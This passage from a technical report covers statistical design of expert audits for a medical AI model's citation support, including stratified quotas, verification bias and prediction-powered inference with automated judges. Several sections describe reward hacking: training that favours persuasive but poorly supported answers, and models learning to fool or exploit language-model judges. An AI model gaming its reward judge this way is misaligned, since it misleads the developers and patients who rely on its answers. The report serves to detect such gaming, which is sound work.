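Suppose raters have judged every answer in the invented medical model's pool. Approved answers make up 80% of the pool, and 65/80 = 81.25% of them are supported. Rejected answers make up the other 20%, and 5/20 = 25% of them are supported. The formula gives 0.80 × 81.25% + 0.20 × 25% = 70%. This is the right figure however many answers experts check in each stratum, because the weights come from the pool, not the sample. Subtracting it from the known approval rate of 80% gives a gap of 10 percentage points.

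Stratifying saves some labels even when experts check both strata at the same rate. A simple random sample of 100 answers could easily contain 75 approved answers or 85, and this chance variation would affect the estimate of the gap. Fixed quotas for each stratum remove that variation, which in the invented model lowers the variance per answer from 0.19 to 0.159. Detecting the 10-point gap then takes about 125 answers instead of 150.

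The saving depends on how well the strata separate supported answers from unsupported ones. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers after grouping images by how likely the classifier was to be right. This cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on the CIFAR-10 dataset but did not reduce it on Dmlab Frames.

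### Where another label helps most

With $n_h$ checked answers in stratum $h$ and a large pool, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S)=\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,s_h(1-s_h)}{n_h}$$

One more label in stratum $h$ lowers this by $W_h^2 s_h(1-s_h)/[n_h(n_h+1)]$. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that an auditor who always gives the next label to the stratum with the largest reduction ends up with the best possible division at every budget. Apart from rounding, this is the *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934:

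$$n_h\propto W_h\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the expert verdicts within the stratum. A stratum, even one of highly approved answers, should therefore get more than its proportional share of labels only if expert verdicts vary more there than elsewhere. Yes/no verdicts vary most when half the answers are supported.

In the invented model, the standard deviation is 0.39 among approved answers and 0.43 among rejected ones. Multiplying each by its group's share of the pool gives 0.312 and 0.087, so approved answers should get 78% of the labels, slightly less than their 80% share of the pool. This adjustment lowers the variance by only 0.2% compared with proportional quotas, so it is hardly worth making. If approved answers instead get 90% of the labels, the audit needs 15% more labels for the same precision, and if they get 95%, it needs nearly 60% more.

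Proportional quotas are usually close to the best ones because the standard deviation of expert verdicts changes slowly with the share of answers that are supported. It is 0.5 when half of a stratum's answers are supported, 0.4 at 80% and 0.3 at 90%. It becomes small only when experts nearly always give the same verdict, for example 0.1 at 99%. Differences in checking time can matter more. If each answer in stratum $h$ takes time $c_h$ to check, the best quota is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)/c_h}$, where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of all answers and $s_h$ is the share of its answers that are supported. If approved answers tend to cite long trial reports that take four times as long to check, the extra time halves their quota relative to the others.

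### What a check of approved answers alone would miss

Only labels on approved answers help estimate the unsupported-approval rate. With 200 labels in proportional quotas, 160 go to approved answers and the standard error of the rate is 3.1 percentage points. Moving the other 40 labels to approved answers would lower it to 2.8. The improvement is small because raters already approve 80% of the invented model's answers. If they approved only 30%, moving all the labels to approved answers would raise the number of useful labels from 60 to 200.

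But an audit that checks only approved answers can't estimate the gap between approval and support. It would show that 65% of all answers are both approved and supported, but not how many of the 20% that raters rejected are supported. Total support could be anywhere from 65% to 85%, so the gap could be from 15 points to −5.

Medical researchers know a version of this problem as *verification bias*. Doctors usually order the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening result was abnormal, so studies of the screening test have little information about everyone else. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have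 cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each full group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan catches about 57%.

The same error occurs when experts check approved answers at a higher rate and the analysis leaves out the weights. Suppose experts check 160 approved answers from the invented model and only 20 rejected ones. On average they find 30 unsupported answers in the approved group and 15 in the rejected group, so raters appear to approve 67% of unsupported answers when the true figure is 50%.

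Weights remove this bias but can't make up for a sample that is too small. In Cronin and Vickers' example, if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected estimate would be 77% instead of 57%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Each of those cases represents ten patients, so chance differences have large effects. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high screening results. The corrected measure of the screening test's accuracy was right on average, but it was only about as precise as one from a study of 100 fully tested people. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. This imprecision is the best argument for a minimum quota among rejected answers. An audit of the gap is less affected by chance than these examples,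 though, because the overall share supported doesn't have a small, uncertain number in its denominator.

Checking rejected answers less thoroughly than approved ones creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. Using a better test for patients with positive results than for those with negative ones makes the screening test look more accurate than it is. The same could happen if specialists read the sources for approved answers while a junior colleague skimmed those for rejected ones. If the colleague tended to agree with the raters, the audit would count too few rejected answers as supported and overstate the gap between approved and rejected answers.

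### Training shifts output towards high scores

The best reason to check high-scoring answers more often is that training will produce more of them. Suppose that the penalty on KL distance is $\beta$ times the distance. For a given prompt $x$, the model with the highest reward after the penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward score of answer $y$ and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Training *tilts* the starting model's distribution by multiplying the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score. A smaller penalty allows a stronger tilt.

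Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this formula to work out which errors in a reward model do the most damage. They assume that, for every prompt, the true quality of the starting model's answers has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The reward scores have the same distribution but may rank the answers wrongly. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of answers with score $u$. Their theorem gives the average quality of the trained model's answers as

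$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The denominator makes the weights add up to one. The KL distance depends only on $\beta$, so two reward models that rank answers differently can move the model equally far but lead to answers of very different quality. Errors near $u=1$ matter most because the weight grows exponentially with the score.

Zhang and colleagues then computed what happens when a reward model reverses the order of the best answers and ranks all the others correctly. The trained model seems fine at small KL distances, but at larger ones its win rate against the starting model collapses. By contrast, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best achievable results at moderate distances. Their experimental results were consistent with this. They trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer,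 and refined the rubrics by comparing pairs of candidate answers. On medical prompts, one round of comparing answers from a very strong model raised the win rate against a reference model from 21.7% to 26.5%, while comparing answers from a weaker model raised it only to 22.4%.

The same weighted average applies to support if $q(u)$ is the share of answers with score $u$ that experts would find supported. Suppose that the invented model's highest-scoring tenth of answers is only 60% supported, because some of the most persuasive answers have poor evidence. The other nine tenths must then be 71.1% supported, since the total is 70%. If training increases the top tenth to half of all output, support becomes

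$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 71.1\%\approx 65.6\%$$

Support has fallen by 4.4 points, although the share supported within each stratum hasn't changed. If raters approve everything in the top tenth, approval rises from 80% to 89%, the gap between approval and support widens from 10 points to 23, and the unsupported-approval rate rises from 18.75% to 29%. Support falls here because the reward model gives the highest scores to answers with worse evidence. In the invented model, support rises when training only eliminates rejected answers.

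This doesn't take much training. Under the theorem's assumptions, the top tenth grows to half of all output at a KL distance of only about 0.9, and to 87% at a distance of 2. An audit that checked 200 answers in proportion to the starting model's output would have only 20 labels for the answers that make up that 87%.

The forecast has some serious limits. The tilt acts separately on each prompt, so it makes high-scoring answers more common relative to other answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't change which prompts users send. If the top tenth of the pool is mostly answers to easy questions, training won't make such answers half of the output. Auditors who want a forecast should therefore sample several answers per prompt and rank the scores within each prompt, which requires no expert time. Real training also doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, and the model may start giving kinds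 of answers that the starting model almost never gave. In that case, support can change within strata as well.

Auditors can separate changes in the share of answers in each stratum from changes in support within strata if they define the strata by reward score and use the same cut-offs and reward model at every checkpoint. The reward model can score a large pool of answers from each checkpoint, which gives the stratum shares almost exactly, so experts need to estimate only the proportion of answers supported within each stratum. If unsupported answers become more common only because the shares change, this suggests that the reward model already scored such answers too highly before training began. A fall in support within a high-scoring stratum suggests that the model being trained has learned new ways to earn those scores.

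However, splitting the top stratum more finely by reward score may not help. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a test set contained 500 good answers and 500 that exploited the reward model, all with scores above 0.85. The average scores were 0.91 and 0.89. They were close partly because both groups were selected for high scores. But a developer faces much the same selection after training, when most answers score highly and the score does little to distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

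### The price of extra labels at the top

Oversampling the top tenth makes the estimate for that stratum more precise but, beyond a point, makes the overall estimate less precise. The table shows standard errors for 200 labels, using the invented support rates of 60% and 71.1%. The last column gives the standard error of the audit's forecast of support if the top-tenth stratum grows to half of all output and nothing changes within strata.

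| Labels in the top tenth | Labels elsewhere | Top tenth | All answers now | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 11.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.7 points |
| 60 | 140 | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 4.9 points | 4.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 150 | 50 | 4.0 points | 5.8 points | 3.8 points |

With 150 labels in the top tenth, the standard error falls from 11 points to 4 for that stratum but rises from 3.2 points to 5.8 for all answers. A proportional audit of about 62 answers would estimate overall support as precisely, so for that purpose the developer has wasted more than two thirds of the labels. The forecast for future output is also slightly worse than with an even split, because half of that output still comes from the other strata.

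The second row is a much better trade-off, because raising the top tenth's quota from 20 to 60 nearly halves the standard error for that tenth and raises the overall standard error by only 0.3 points. An even split gives the best forecast, and Neyman allocation would recommend the same split if each group were weighted by its expected future share of one half.

Auditors who oversample highly approved answers also need to weight each group by its share of all answers when they report a total. If experts check 150 answers from the top tenth and 50 from the rest, the unweighted average of their verdicts is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 71.1% = 62.8%. The correct weights give 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 71.1% = 70%. A developer who compared the unweighted average with one from an earlier proportional audit would see a fall of about 7 points even if nothing had changed.

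### When confident scores set the quotas

Neyman allocation requires the share supported in each stratum, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. A score that predicts the expert verdict is an obvious substitute. If the scores in a stratum are all near 1, the predicted variance is small and the formula allocates few labels to that stratum.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this with AttributedQA, in which 19 question-answering systems answer the same 1,000 questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each answer, and an automatic score predicted each verdict. Liu and colleagues hid the human verdicts and revealed only the ones that each sampling method requested, with a budget of 250 per system. They could then measure each method's accuracy by mean-squared error, the average squared difference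 between its estimate of the share of supported answers and the true share.

Dividing the answers into ten strata by score and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size made the estimates much more accurate. For the RTR-2 system, a simple random sample of the same size had 2.7 times the mean-squared error. The benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the answers, so it came from the information in the scores.

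Using the scores to set unequal quotas was much less reliable. Compared with proportional quotas in the same strata, it changed the mean-squared error by between −49.5% and +71.7%, with reductions for 13 of the 19 systems. The biggest improvement was for RTR-2, where all the verdicts within each of the five lowest strata agreed, so labels there were wasted. The biggest loss was for a system that searched for evidence after answering and then reranked what it found. Almost all the scores in its top stratum were close to 1, so the formula cut the quota there from 25 labels to 5. But only 77% of those answers were supported, so the verdicts still varied considerably.

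This failure is especially worrying for an expert support audit, because a reward model that overrates persuasive answers gives its most confident scores to the answers experts need to check. Suppose the invented model's auditors took reward scores as predictions of support, and the scores implied 98% support in the top tenth and 70% elsewhere. The formula would assign 7 of 200 labels to the top tenth, compared with 21 if the auditors used the true rates of 60% and 71.1%.

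Overconfident scores seem to cause such losses in general. When Liu and colleagues pushed the scores' probabilities closer to 0 and 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests across AttributedQA and three collections of human preferences. Pulling the probabilities towards the middle lowered the error in 20 of the 27, mostly because it made the quotas closer to proportional.

Lower average error may not lead to better decisions. With 100 labels for each of the 19 systems, score-based quotas led to the wrong choice of best system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas. A developer who uses audits to choose among checkpoints should therefore be cautious about quotas whose only advantage is more precise estimates for most checkpoints.

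Auditors could instead spend some of the labels on a pilot and use its results to set the remaining quotas. This avoids relying on the scores, but a small pilot can also be misleading. If 90% of a stratum's answers are supported, a pilot of ten answers will find no failures 35% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the formula gives the stratum no more labels. Morikawa and colleagues report that, after sparse pilots, methods of this kind could have more than ten times the error of the best allocation. Their own method keeps some uncertainty about each stratum's variance, so it continues to sample strata that look uniform. In a test on online comments, it came within about 8% of the best achievable error and beat equal quotas by 7–14%.

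Pilots also make the final intervals harder to calculate. If a pilot happens to find few failures in a stratum and the auditor then checks fewer answers there, the misleading pilot labels keep a larger weight in the final average. In Liu and colleagues' tests of pilot-based quotas, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 75% of the time for some systems. For a team without relevant past labels, Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling in five to ten strata, or fewer when the budget is small.

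### How financial auditors look for overstatement

Financial auditors have a similar problem. A company's books may overstate what it owns, and checking every entry would cost too much. The appendix on sampling in the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) describes *monetary-unit sampling*, which directs effort to large items because they may contain the greatest potential overstatement. The auditor selects individual pounds or dollars at random from the total and examines the invoices or balances that contain them. A balance of $10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one of $1,000. The method is still in use, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) has revised example documentation for it.

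The comparison with an expert support audit works quite well if an approval counts as one recorded dollar and a rejection as zero. Unsupported approvals are then overstated entries. Monetary-unit sampling would select only approved answers and estimate the share of recorded value that is false, which is the unsupported-approval rate (15/80 in the invented model). It would never select a supported answer that raters had rejected. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US regulator PCAOB, warns of the equivalent mistake in accounting. An auditor who samples recorded items can't detect understatement from items the company left out, and has to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales.

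The comparison works less well for reward scores. A recorded balance limits how much an asset can be overstated, and it is measured in dollars, which mean the same on every line, whereas a reward score has no such unit. Adding 100 to every score would not change the tilted model, but it would change the sampling probabilities if auditors selected answers in proportion to their scores. The exponential factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is a better measure of size because it determines how much more common an answer will become relative to others for the same prompt. Sampling the starting model's answers in proportion to this factor would preview the trained model's output, though a few very high-scoring answers could dominate the sample.

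*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to select items by value and still estimate the share of total recorded value that is misstated, within a chosen margin and at a chosen confidence level. An auditor who wanted complete certainty would do best to check the largest items first and stop when the remaining ones added up to less than the margin. Random selection allows the auditor to stop much earlier. The method weights each result by the item's share of total value divided by its probability of selection, which corrects for the preference for large items. In simulations, selecting by value gave narrower intervals than selecting every item with equal probability, especially when a few items were much larger than the rest.

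Shekhar and colleagues also consider an AI system that predicts how far each item is misstated. In theory, it is best to select items in proportion to their value times their true misstated fraction. But they let the AI's predictions replace the true fractions only when the auditor has a guaranteed limit on the relative error of every prediction. Without that guarantee, they select by value alone and use the predictions only to adjust the estimate afterwards. This agrees with the AttributedQA results, and few reward models could meet the error limit required for setting quotas.

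The PCAOB also states that all items in the population should have an opportunity to be selected, a requirement that a focus on large items could easily undermine. Auditors may examine certain items in full, such as those that could be seriously misstated on their own, but these then form a separate group. The auditor projects the results from each sampled group only to that group, then adds the projections together. In the Financial Reporting Council's example, 20% of the items in an account hold 90% of the value, and a sample of those items supports a conclusion only about that 90%.

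### A rule for setting quotas

A reasonable design for 200 labels divides the answers into the top tenth by reward score and three strata of 30% each below it. The top tenth gets 60 labels, three times its proportional share, and each of the other strata gets 46 or 47. For the invented model, this adds only about 0.3 points to the standard error of overall support. If the developer cares only about the overall gap, proportional quotas are simpler and slightly better. If the main purpose is to forecast the effects of further training, the top tenth can get up to half the labels.

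Every stratum should get at least 20 labels, even if the formulas or pilot results suggest fewer. This minimum is a matter of judgment. If experts check 20 answers and find all of them supported, as many as 14% of the stratum's answers could still be unsupported, and a smaller quota would rule out very little. Liu and colleagues found that very small quotas also make the intervals unreliable. For one system, with 100 labels and score-based quotas, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time. Auditors with smaller budgets should use fewer strata instead of lowering the minimum.

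*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes an allocation procedure with two safeguards that auditors can copy if they want unequal quotas based on estimated variances. The procedure replaces any variance below a fixed floor with the floor, so a stratum that looks uniform still gets labels. For yes/no verdicts, a floor of 0.09 would treat every stratum as if at least 10% of its verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The procedure then enforces a minimum number of labels in each stratum when it rounds the quotas.

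The auditors should fix the strata and quotas before experts see any answers, choose answers at random within each stratum, and record the selection probabilities. They can examine every answer in a particularly dangerous category, such as doses for newborns, if they make it a separate stratum with its own weight. Experts may also search for striking failures among the highest-scoring answers, but the estimate should exclude these failures because they were not chosen at random. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises auditors not to inspect only the latest high-scoring outputs.

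Unequal quotas also require a different significance test. McNemar's test compares the raw counts of the two kinds of disagreement, and oversampling approved answers inflates one of those counts. The auditors should instead calculate the gap within each stratum, average the gaps using the population weights, and divide that average by its weighted standard error.

The quotas should change at later checkpoints because the stratum shares will have changed. Once half of the output scores above the original cut-off for the top tenth, proportional sampling already gives those answers 100 of 200 labels, so the auditors have no reason to triple their quota. By then the lowest stratum may have shrunk to 2% of the output, and using 20 labels on it would be wasteful. The auditors can merge it with the stratum above, as long as they merge the same two strata in the earlier audits before comparing results.

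## Can automated judges reduce the number of expert labels?

Automated judges can reduce the number of expert labels an audit needs, probably by a fifth to a half, based on current evidence about citation support. An automated judge is a language model or classifier that cheaply predicts the expert verdict for every answer. Auditors can use a random sample of expert labels to measure the judge's errors and correct for them, since those errors would otherwise carry into the result. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the judge and the experts agree on individual answers, and training may change that agreement.

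### Correcting the judge's average

The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge predicts the expert verdict for a large pool of $N$ answers, and the auditors average the predictions. Experts label a further $n$ answers, chosen at random from the same checkpoint's output, and the auditors calculate the judge's mean error on these. Adding the mean error to the average prediction gives the estimate of support:

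$$\hat S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the expert finds answer $i$ supported and 0 if not, $f_i$ is the judge's prediction for that answer, and $\tilde f_j$ is its prediction for answer $j$ in the pool.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the invented medical model's supported answers and 20% of its unsupported ones. If 70% of answers are supported, the judge passes 69% of a pool of 10,000. In a sample of 200, experts find 146 answers supported (73%) and the judge passes 144 (72%). The judge's rate is 1 point too low on the sample, so we add 1 point to its rate on the pool and estimate that 70% of answers are supported. The expert labels alone would give 73%. The judge passed more of the sample than of the pool, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of supported answers, and the method adjusts for this.

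The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can add noise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a tuned version that gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat S_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{pool}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

With $\lambda=0$ the auditors ignore the judge, and with $\lambda=1$ they use the basic method. For a large pool, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of the expert and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example this is 0.69, and the estimate becomes 73 − 0.69 × 3 = 70.9%. The tuned method cuts the variance by 48%, compared with 38% for the basic method. Tuning matters more with a lenient judge. If the judge passed half of the unsupported answers, the basic method would be slightly worse than ignoring the judge, while the tuned method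 would still cut the variance by 20%.

Both versions assume that every answer has the same chance of reaching an expert. When auditors oversample some answers, such as the top tenth by reward score, they need the weighted correction that Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, use:

$$\hat S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-f_i)\right]$$

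In this version, the experts' sample comes from the pool itself. Answer $i$ goes to an expert with probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. If experts check 60 of the 1,000 answers in the top tenth, each error they find there counts about 17 times.

Stratifying by the judge's scores and using those scores to correct the estimate draw on much of the same information, so doing both saves fewer expert labels than the sum of their separate savings. After Liu and colleagues divided answers into ten strata by score, even the best linear correction reduced the mean-squared error by only a further 1.00–5.27%.

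### How many labels a judge saves

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the expert verdicts and $\rho$ their correlation with the judge's. The tuned estimate then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

For 80% power at the 5% level, this has to equal $v=(\Delta/2.80)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference the audit should detect. Chen and colleagues solve for the number of labels:

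$$n=\frac{\sigma^2-vN+\sqrt{(\sigma^2-vN)^2+4vN\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}}{2v}$$

When the pool is much larger than the labelled sample, this is close to $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2/v$. As a rule of thumb, using the judge therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, its squared correlation with the experts. With a yes/no judge, no other unbiased method can reduce the number further.

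The same formula works for the approval-support gap if raters have judged the whole pool. The auditors replace the expert verdict with $D$, which is approval minus support. They replace the judge's prediction with approval minus that prediction. Detecting the invented model's 10-point gap took about 150 labels without a judge. With a squared correlation of 0.5, the rule of thumb gives 75 labels. The full formula gives 78 with a pool of 1,500 answers and 105 with a pool of 150.

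A small pool of unlabelled items can limit the savings from even an excellent judge. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a classifier of pancreatic cells had a squared correlation of 0.98 with the true cell types, but with 500 unlabelled cells it only cut the labels needed from 785 to 306. In their simulations, the benefit of a larger pool levelled off once the pool was about 10 to 20 times the number of labels. The formula was least accurate with fewer than about 25 labels.

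Judges also save few expert labels when failures are rare. The judge that passes 90% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones has a squared correlation of 0.48 when 30% of answers are unsupported. If only 2% were unsupported, the squared correlation would be about 0.10, because most of the answers it rejected would be supported. Chen and colleagues found the same with melanoma, which was present in 1.8% of skin images. Their best classifier distinguished images with melanoma from those without it fairly well, but reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

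### When the audit measures a change

When measuring the change between two checkpoints on the same prompts, a judge saves expert labels to the extent that it predicts the *difference* between the experts' verdicts. A judge can agree well with the experts at each checkpoint and still fail at this. For example, a judge might base its verdicts on topic alone, having learned that answers about rare diseases tend to be poorly supported. It would give both checkpoints the same verdict on every prompt, so its differences would all be zero and save no labels. But if a judge is always too harsh on one topic, it makes the same error at both checkpoints, and the error cancels when the verdicts are subtracted.

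Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six datasets, each containing several systems' machine translations of the same texts. They hid most of the human scores and compared pairs of systems using 20 to 200 labelled texts and 800 unlabelled ones. With GEMBA, a language-model judge, the 95% intervals from the judge alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

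Using the same texts for both systems was almost always more efficient than using different ones, though the advantage was smaller with a judge than without. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual normal test could produce too many false alarms when there were few labels. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a result would arise by chance, was more reliable but less powerful.

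### How well judges agree with people about support

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human and automated judges on citations. Trained assessors and GPT-4o judged whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to 6,742 sentences from question-answering systems. They chose the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases compared with the assessors' 35%. If only full support counts as support, the published counts imply a squared correlation of about 0.22 between GPT-4o's labels and the assessors', so this judge would save roughly a fifth of the expert labels.

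Some of the disagreement came from the assessors. When another person rechecked a sample of the disagreements without seeing any labels, they matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31% of the time. Better human labels might therefore increase the saving. In a second part of the study, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and the squared correlation was higher, at about 0.42. The topics were different, but some of the increase probably came from assessors accepting labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Experts in an audit should judge without seeing the automated verdict, because the correction can't remove an error they have copied from the judge.

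Newer judges seem to do better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of them deliberately corrupted. The models' verdicts on whether the source supported the claim agreed with the reference labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A positive kappa can't exceed the correlation between two sets of yes/no verdicts, so the squared correlation was at least 0.34 for the judge with the lowest kappa and at least 0.49 for the judge with the highest. These figures may overstate how good the judges are, because a council of six language models proposed the labels that a human then reviewed, and two of the eight judges belonged to that council. On the 115 support decisions where the council had disagreed, its members matched the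 human's final label only 43–67% of the time.

An automated judge can match the average human score and still be of little use if it often disagrees with humans on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored how well the retrieved text backed each answer. Their averages were 1.67 and 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 2, but kappa was only 0.40. Prediction-powered inference can easily correct a difference in averages, but it can't make up for weak agreement on individual answers.

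Agreement also varies with the model whose answers the judge is checking. Liu and colleagues' results for 19 systems that answered the same questions imply that strata based on one judge's scores explained about 32% of the variance in human verdicts for one system and 66% for another. Checkpoints of one model are probably more alike than these systems, but it would still be risky to assume that a correlation measured at the first checkpoint will hold at the last.

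### What training can do to the judge

Suppose training teaches the invented model to make unsupported answers look better sourced. Experts still find 70% of its answers supported, and the judge still passes 90% of those. But the judge now passes 50% of the unsupported answers instead of 20%, so the judge's overall pass rate rises from 69% to 78%.

A developer who used the judge alone would report a 9-point improvement that didn't happen. With 10,000 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 77% to 79%, which would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Reusing the first checkpoint's correction of +1 point would give 79%, which is no better. A fresh random sample of expert labels would, on average, give a correction of −8 points and bring the estimate back to 70%.

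Fresh labels keep the estimate valid, but they can't restore its precision. Each label provides less information than the auditors planned for because the judge's squared correlation with the experts has fallen from 0.48 to 0.20. The table shows how this affects an audit designed to detect growth in the gap from 10 to 15 points. Its squared correlations are between the judge's and the experts' differences. Without a judge, the audit needs about 590 labels per checkpoint if the checkpoints share prompts and their values of $D$ have a correlation of 0.5.

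| Squared correlation assumed | Labels per checkpoint | Power if it is really 0.5 | Power if it is really 0.2 | Power if it is really 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 470 | 94% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 295 | 80% | 60% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 180 | 58% | 40% | 34% |

A plan that assumes a value of 0.5 needs half as many expert labels. If the true value is 0.2, power falls from 80% to 60%, and the minimum detectable change rises from 5 points to 6.3. This loss of power occurs when the model has become better at making unsupported answers look convincing, which is the case the audit is meant to catch.

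There is little direct evidence of such a decline during training. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a health-coaching model on the preferences of a language-model judge. A specialist then compared pairs of replies without knowing which reply the judge preferred or which stage of training the replies came from. The specialist agreed with the judge on 90% of pairs from the third round of training, 80% from the sixth, 65% from the ninth and 75% from the twelfth. Each figure is based on only 20 pairs, so chance could explain the differences. Long and colleagues suggest that in later pairs both replies were competent and differed only subtly. If so, a judge can become less useful during training even if the model never learns to exploit it.

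*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models trained with reinforcement learning. The evaluation judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.786 against 0.807 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement). However, the responses covered a wide range of judge scores, which makes agreement easier. The figure also combines all the models, so it can't show whether the judge's agreement with the raters declined late in training. Harmfulness may also be easier to judge than whether a source supports a medical claim.

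The judge can change even when the model doesn't. Naboulsi used a judge that searched the web to check whether citations existed. Its searches became less reliable during data collection, and it began failing to confirm real works, which made fabrication look more common. To detect such changes, auditors who use a judge with live search should rerun it on a fixed set of old answers at each checkpoint.

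The safest plan is to assume a squared correlation near the low end of the range the evidence supports. A pilot leaves the value uncertain, since an estimate of 0.5 from 50 labels is compatible with true values from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. For a first audit of citation support, 0.2 is a sensible assumption. It reduces the number of labels by only a fifth, but if the judge turns out to be better, the audit will have more power than planned. Later audits can use the lowest value from the checkpoints audited so far.

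### Why the reward judge should not be the audit judge

Many developers now use a language-model judge to supply the reward. Reusing its scores in the audit would be convenient but could be misleading, because training selects for answers that this judge scores highly, whether or not they deserve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying phrases the judge favoured. The optimiser found this weakness without any hint from its earlier attempts. On the judge's scores alone, the result looked the same as a real improvement.

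*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same problem across whole training runs. The trained models all ended up with almost the highest possible reward, whether or not their judges reasoned before scoring. A separate, stronger judge gave increasingly high scores to the models trained with reasoning judges, but found that the other models had learned to exploit their judges. The training judges' own scores did not reveal this difference. The separate judge's high scores were not proof of better answers either, because the models had earned them by learning to write answers that also deceive other language-model judges.

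Prediction-powered inference would still correct the reward judge's bias, but the judge would save almost no labels. If training continues until the judge passes 99% of answers while experts find 70% supported, its verdicts hardly vary and so can't predict the experts' labels well. Even if experts found every answer it rejected unsupported, its squared correlation with their labels would be at most about 0.02.

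An audit judge should therefore be a different model, with access to the full sources, whose scores play no part in training. A different model may still make some of the same mistakes as the reward judge. Thakur and colleagues gave a second language model, Llama 3.1, the cases on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. In the main part of the study, Llama 3.1's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. If the reward judge and the audit judge make similar mistakes, training against one will also cause errors in the other's scores, and only the expert labels will reveal them.

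## What happens to the audit when experts make mistakes?

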